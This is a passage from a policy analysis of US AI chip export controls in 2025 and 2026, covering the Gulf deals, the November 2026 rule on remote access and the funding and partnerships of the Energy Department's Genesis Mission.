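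ITA did include a weak form of the test the critics wanted. It said a proposal would generally be stronger if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Consensus Drift argues that this criterion fits too many markets to single any out. The paper acknowledges that officials may be assembling a catalog first and choosing countries later, and that they may be reluctant to rank countries after the anger over the diffusion rule. It considers that reluctance misplaced, since a country is unlikely to resent hearing that Washington wants to compete for its business.

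A long list of export packages does little harm by itself, because adding one costs the government almost nothing. But the think tank IFP calls the program's financial resources modest and argues that the government lacks the diplomatic and technical capacity to make deals in every market. Winter-Levy and Tawil's criticism will therefore matter most when the department decides which of the 33 consortia get loans and an ambassador's attention. If most of that help goes to sales in rich allied countries, they will have been right. They concede that the alternative is also risky, because deals that need government support are the most likely to become costly projects with little use.

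### Agreements with the Gulf and sales to China

The administration's largest chip deals came from direct talks between governments. In May 2025, Trump and Emirati leaders announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, while Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, announced a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips. The licenses came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. American officials have come close to describing these agreements as models for the export program, according to Consensus Drift.

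Qatar's agreement came a year later, on November 23, 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce will authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers in Qatar run by American companies. The total is at least three times the diffusion rule's quota for ordinary buyers in a middle-group country, and newer chips are much more powerful than the H100s used to calculate that quota.

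The Qatari buyers must accept rules on physical security, remote access and checks on their customers, and BIS will monitor them. The administration still trades chips for security promises, as Biden's officials had planned to, but it negotiates with each country separately and has no published scale. Two-thirds of Qatar's allowance goes to American operators, which are easier for the US government to supervise than a foreign state company.

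The administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier controls, and in July it reversed that decision. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for chips of that class with case-by-case review. The conditions include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The license requirement remains, including for Chinese-headquartered companies' data centers in other countries.

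### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could often rent American chips that they could not buy. For most of 2025 and 2026, BIS had no specific license requirement for foreign data centers that rented American chips to Chinese customers. Early in 2026, the agency considered a different kind of control that would have based license terms on how much computing power the buyer wanted. It withdrew the proposal before issuing it, according to Fudan University.

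On November 16, the day the Commerce Department named the 33 packages, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule aimed at rented computing power. It took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that the center will provide a significant amount of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

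BIS set the limit at 12 million TPP, the measure of processing performance it also used in the diffusion rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 chips of the H100's class, far fewer than companies use to train frontier models. BIS counts data centers that share resources over a network together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites.

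The control also applies after delivery, so a data center that takes on a large Chinese customer a year after its chips arrive must get a license then. Operators already serving such customers had 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, saying they do not pose the same threat. It will review other applications case by case, which lets it block large rentals to Chinese companies without banning them all.

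The rule also requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. They don't need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment.

The best-known suspicions in the region concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, which had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, was helping Chinese companies get around export controls. The allegations are unproven, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. The case shows why BIS wanted a rule on rentals. Passing restricted chips on to China without a license would clearly have been illegal, but letting a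 Chinese customer use them over a network was much harder to prosecute. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule, removing the worldwide license requirement for chips and the control on exporting model weights. The new policy covers the hardware used to train frontier models but no longer lists their weights as a controlled item. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had advised the administration to keep some version of the country tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. BIS dropped the tiers but kept the idea that some countries deserve less trust. It had complained that Biden's rule downgraded dozens of countries, but it now warned that it might downgrade any country that tolerates evasion of the new rule.

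This part of the rule is in tension with the export program. Winter-Levy and Tawil had named Southeast Asia and Latin America among the markets that China was trying to win. Four of the five countries that BIS singled out are in Southeast Asia, and the fifth is Latin America's largest economy. The new requirement does make the program's priority licensing more valuable, for example to Malaysian buyers who previously needed no license, but the Commerce Department is offering to shorten a delay that it created.

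Other parts of the government seem to have led the work on the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say publicly that someone else wrote their regulations. One possible explanation is that the Commerce Department, which promotes chip sales, did not want to be held responsible for the rule.

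### A shipment to Malaysia

Suppose a supplier wants to send 10,000 H100-class chips, or about 158 million TPP, to a new data center in the Malaysian state of Johor. Malaysia was in the diffusion rule's middle group. Assume for now that the data center has no Chinese customers and its owner has no Chinese parent.

| Rules | American owner | Malaysian owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion rule, as written | No separate license if the owner has "universal" approval and stays within its limits; otherwise a license | License, with approval presumed while the country's quota lasts |
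| May 2025 to November 18, 2026 | No license | No license |
| From November 19, 2026 | No license, but the exporter must report the shipment | License |

Under the diffusion rule, an American owner with universal approval could have put no more than 7% of its chips in Malaysia, so it would have needed at least 143,000 chips worldwide to place 10,000 there. A Malaysian owner ordering 10,000 chips would have used a fifth of the national quota. After May 2025 neither limit applied in practice, and the older controls did not require a license for Malaysia.

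If the owner plans to rent 1,000 of the chips to a company based in Shanghai, the exporter needs a license under the November 2026 rule. This applies even if the data center's owner is American, because the exemption for American companies covers only the requirement for the five countries. If the exporter did not know of the plan and the owner signs the customer later, the owner must apply for the license. No one needs a license for the rental if the Shanghai company will use the chips only to recommend products to shoppers.

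Japanese cloud companies have lost the most from the change in rules. The Biden administration would have let them apply for the same universal approval as American companies, because Japan was a partner country. They now need a license for every shipment of advanced chips to Johor, as Malaysian companies do.

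## The Genesis Mission's first year, November 2025 to November 2026

In the second week of December 2025, about two weeks after Trump signed the order, the Energy Department announced its first Genesis funding, $320 million for AI projects, mostly at the national laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million of this for a consortium that builds AI models for science, Clare Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, for the American Institute of Physics. Four laboratories shared another $40 million for the American Science Cloud, a system for distributing models and data to researchers, according to *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* (Almeida, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells grant-writing software.

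The department published its list of 26 scientific challenges on February 12, 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). The date fits the order's timetable, which gave Kratsios until late February to expand Wright's first list.

Success would be much easier to verify for some of the challenges than for others. One is to build nuclear power plants faster, which can be checked against construction schedules. Another is "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos", which has occupied physicists for a century. IFP contrasted the list with the Manhattan Project's single goal. In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, it urged the department to define its goals more concretely, and Congress to provide the money and then hold the department to those goals. In July, Gil instead announced that the list would grow to 33, according to ANS's *Nuclear is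 prominent in Genesis Mission projects*.

### From 5,000 applications to 297 projects

In March 2026 the department invited research teams to compete for $293 million. Teams could apply for a Phase I award of $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, or a Phase II award of $6 million to $15 million over three years. The department received more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). In *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (Axios, 2026), Gil said this was about two and a half times as many as the department's next largest competition had drawn.

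On July 22 the department selected 278 projects, or about one application in 18. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies lead few projects, but 157 take part, compared with 142 universities. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department still had to negotiate each award and could cancel it for any reason.

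A second round on October 8 made 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six more Phase I awards. The department counted 297 projects in the first year, one more than the sum of the two rounds. By then the mission involved more than a dozen federal agencies. The National Science Foundation, for example, was investing with the Energy Department in autonomous laboratories, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

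Three of the projects show the range of the work:

- **Nuclear construction.** The largest award in July was $60 million over three years to build nuclear plants faster and more safely and to cut their operating costs. This appears to be Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory, which Penn State, a partner in the project, described as the first Phase II award.
- **RNA structures.** A team led by the University of California San Diego plans to make the database of known RNA structures five times as large. An AI model can learn to predict how a molecule folds only if it has enough solved examples, and biologists have far fewer for RNA than for proteins. The team hopes to use the models to engineer hardier crops and useful microbes.
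- **Particle accelerators.** Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a project to run accelerators autonomously and design new ones faster. Operators now spend much of their time adjusting magnets and other equipment to keep a beam stable. The laboratories would share one AI system for this instead of each building its own.

The numbers given for these projects are targets. In October Gil said that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what the teams will build and reports no measured gains for these three projects. That isn't surprising, because a nine-month project chosen in July 2026 can't finish before about April 2027. Yet Phase I teams that want a Phase II award must apply by December 17, 2026, according to the New Jersey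 Institute of Technology's summary of the call, so they will have to request 10 or 20 times as much money after less than five months of work.

### The first version of the platform

The order's target date for demonstrating the American Science and Security Platform was August 21, 2026. In February, Gil told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that he planned to show a "minimum viable product" later in the year but had not decided how to demonstrate it.

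By July 22, a month before the deadline, the department was ready to offer the platform to its new awardees. They would get software for building AI agents, models and other software from industry partners, and time on supercomputers at the laboratories and partner facilities. These resources are useful to a university team that could not afford them, but most resemble what a well-funded laboratory can already buy or borrow. Automated experiments were the more distinctive part of Trump's plan, and the department was still at an early stage with them. In October it put $30 million over three years into four testbeds for robotics and autonomous science, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

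Most of the order's other deadlines are for inventories and plans, which the department can complete without publishing anything, so outsiders have little to check. Officials spoke of meeting the goals "on an ongoing basis" rather than promising to deliver everything on fixed dates, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*.

The department has also been slow to say how it will measure its main goal, doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked Wright how he would measure it. Wright proposed tracking how quickly researchers find new drugs, or whether $1 trillion of annual spending could yield $2 trillion worth of progress, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*. The second answer restates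 the goal in dollars without explaining how to value a discovery. In October the department started a program in metascience, the study of how research works, to advance the goal. The step is sensible but came almost a year after officials first promised to double productivity, and they will need a baseline from before the mission began.

### Where the money comes from

Congress added very little money specifically for this work. The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI partnerships between laboratories and companies, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025). It gave another $115 million to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the nuclear arsenal. The first $320 million in awards drew on that law and on "other DOE appropriations", according to the department's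 announcement, reprinted in insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The law's two sums total $265 million, so at least $55 million of the awards came from the department's regular budget.

The $293 million call also relied on existing programs. Six offices issued it, including those for science, nuclear energy and the cleanup of old weapons sites. The largest, the Office of Science, funds most of the department's basic research. The administration asked for $7.09 billion for the office for fiscal 2026, but Congress gave it $8.40 billion, an increase of 1.9%, according to AAS's *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Spending Bills* (2026). That increase is about $160 million, just over half the size of the call.

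For fiscal 2027 the administration again proposed cutting the office's budget, this time by 15%. A House bill would instead raise it by 1%, to $8.5 billion, with more for AI and quantum research in support of Genesis, according to AIP's *The Week of May 18, 2026* (2026). House appropriators also asked the department for a briefing on how much support the mission will need in the future. Gil has said that Genesis will last only if Congress appropriates more money for research and passes a bipartisan law to establish it. The administration's proposed cut seems to conflict with the first condition.

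In July 2026 several news outlets reported that the government was putting $5 billion into Genesis. According to Stan, that figure covers a mixture of awards, other funding, datasets and access to facilities that more than 15 agencies pledged, so it is not an appropriation. Datasets and time at a facility can be valuable to scientists, but agencies that already own them don't need new money to share them. The 278 projects announced the same day account for only about $200 million to $270 million of the total, if all but the nuclear award fall within the Phase I limits.

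All of these figures are small compared with spending on the Manhattan Project, which at its peak cost 0.4% of GDP in a year, equivalent to about $120 billion in today's economy of roughly $30 trillion. Genesis awards in the first year total about $700 million, or 0.0023% of GDP: $320 million in December 2025, $60 million for the nuclear project, $159 million for the October Phase II awards, and between $142 million and $213 million for 284 Phase I projects.

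| Measure of Genesis money | Amount | Share of GDP | Manhattan Project's peak year would be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added by Congress in 2025 | $265 million | 0.0009% | About 450 times as large |
| Awards in the first year | About $700 million | 0.0023% | About 170 times as large |
| Pledges from all agencies, July 2026 | $5 billion | 0.017% | 24 times as large |

The comparison overstates Genesis's relative funding, because many of its awards cover three years and the Manhattan Project figure covers one. The bottom row also includes borrowed datasets as if they were cash.

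### Does Genesis take money from other physics?

Because Genesis had so little new money, researchers soon suspected that it would grow at the expense of their own work. The department reorganized in November 2025, and observers told Adrian Cho, a reporter for *Science*, that the Office of Science could shrink into an "office of misfit research". In March 2026 the department merged its nuclear physics and high energy physics programs. Physicists expected it to cut their budgets to pay for Genesis, Cho reported in *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers*.

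Nuclear physicists voiced the strongest concern, although Congress gave their program a record $866 million for fiscal 2026, 5% more than the year before. Leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics acknowledged the increase in a letter to Congress, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, which they wrote because of "significant concern" among their members about research funding.

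The program spends 57% of its money on operating accelerators and other facilities and another 20% on construction, according to slides by the official who runs it, Rameika (2026), in *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*. That leaves 23%, or about $199 million, for research, including the grants that pay for students and postdocs. Almeida gives a similar figure, $196 million, and describes it as the result of an 18% cut. A cut of that size would have removed about $43 million from research in a year when the whole program gained about $41 million. Facilities and construction must therefore have received the whole increase as well as the money cut from research, which would explain the loss without Genesis.

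Almeida also writes that physicists expected Genesis to take a further 10% from every program in the Office of Science, leaving nothing to renew the third of ordinary grants that expire each year. This is the most serious charge, but it has the least evidence behind it. Ten percent of the nuclear physics budget would be $87 million, or 44% of its research money, which would be enough to eliminate the renewals. But 10% of the whole Office of Science would be $840 million, nearly three times the $293 million funding call. The true share is probably smaller, or applies only to research spending, unless the department is paying for much more Genesis work than it has announced.

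Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, called the mission a "Genesis tax" on the department's other research at the June hearing. Wright replied that it takes nothing from the research programs, because AI tools are useful in every field. Some of the money does stay in physics, since Rameika's slides describe nuclear and particle physicists preparing their data for AI systems, building models and improving accelerators under the Genesis name. In March 2026 the department also announced more than $320 million in ordinary research awards for 217 projects in fields including nuclear and particle physics (Department of Energy, 2026). But a group that measures the decay of rare nuclei can't use another group's AI software grant to pay its students.

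Later in the hearing, Wright undercut his own answer when he defended a proposed 54% cut to biological and environmental research as moving money to "where it will make the most impact". As an example, he said Genesis would improve hurricane tracking. The 2027 request would also cut basic energy sciences by 20% and nuclear and high energy physics by 9% each, with most of the losses in research, AIP reported.

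Gil, too, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, in an interview that AIP published on November 20, 2026 (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The dispute depends partly on what counts as diversion. Critics have not shown that the department took money Congress set aside for another purpose. But it almost certainly uses flat research budgets to favor AI projects over other work, because the new money from Congress covers well under half of the awards.

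Most of the department's scientific allies want Genesis to continue, but with its own money. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), which represents universities, companies and scientific societies, warned that core research had fallen 8.4% in two years and that AI and quantum programs might reduce it further. It supported up to $5 billion in extra funding for Genesis and other technology programs, once Congress had met the office's core needs. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under Biden, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be one part of federal research, not a substitute for other agencies' work.

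Foster also complained about who decides. In September 2025 the department replaced six advisory committees, each covering one scientific field, with a single committee for the whole Office of Science. He told Wright that projects now appeared without "the independent set of eyes" that the old committees had provided. The department says it selected the Genesis projects by merit review, but reviewers who rank AI proposals against each other don't decide how much funding should go to AI.

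### What the companies give and get

The government's partners have pledged more than the government has awarded. In February 2026 the Department of Energy set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, in which companies and public institutions collaborate through working groups. On October 8 the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia committed $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, Wilkinson reported, which leaves $700 million for the other eight, including Anthropic and Google. The October total may include some of the more than $800 million in partner commitments that the department announced in July.

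The $2.4 billion is more than three times the first year's public awards, but credits only let scientists use a company's products. They can't pay a salary or buy a microscope, and they usually cost the company less than their face value. Researchers who build their methods on a company's chips or models may keep buying them after the credits run out. Phase II applicants also had to bring in a private partner, which gave companies a place in the largest projects. Some of the mission's collaborators, such as Microsoft and IBM, also lead export packages.

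Trump left Wright to decide who owns the results, and the public announcements of the awards and pledges do not settle the question. Under ordinary federal law, universities and small companies can usually keep the inventions they make with federal grants, while the government gets a free license to use them. AI makes this rule harder to apply. If a university trains a model on a national laboratory's data, using a company's software and computing credits, all three could have a claim to the model or to discoveries made with it, and the contracts between them will matter more than the general rule. In August 2026 the department launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which suggests that it wants to make some models public.

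Three private companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest general-purpose AI models as of late 2026, and all three contribute to the consortium. They keep control of their models and choose what to provide to the Energy Department's researchers. No federal step in 2026 changed that. In October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. The announcement did not transfer any company's models, data centers or staff to the government.
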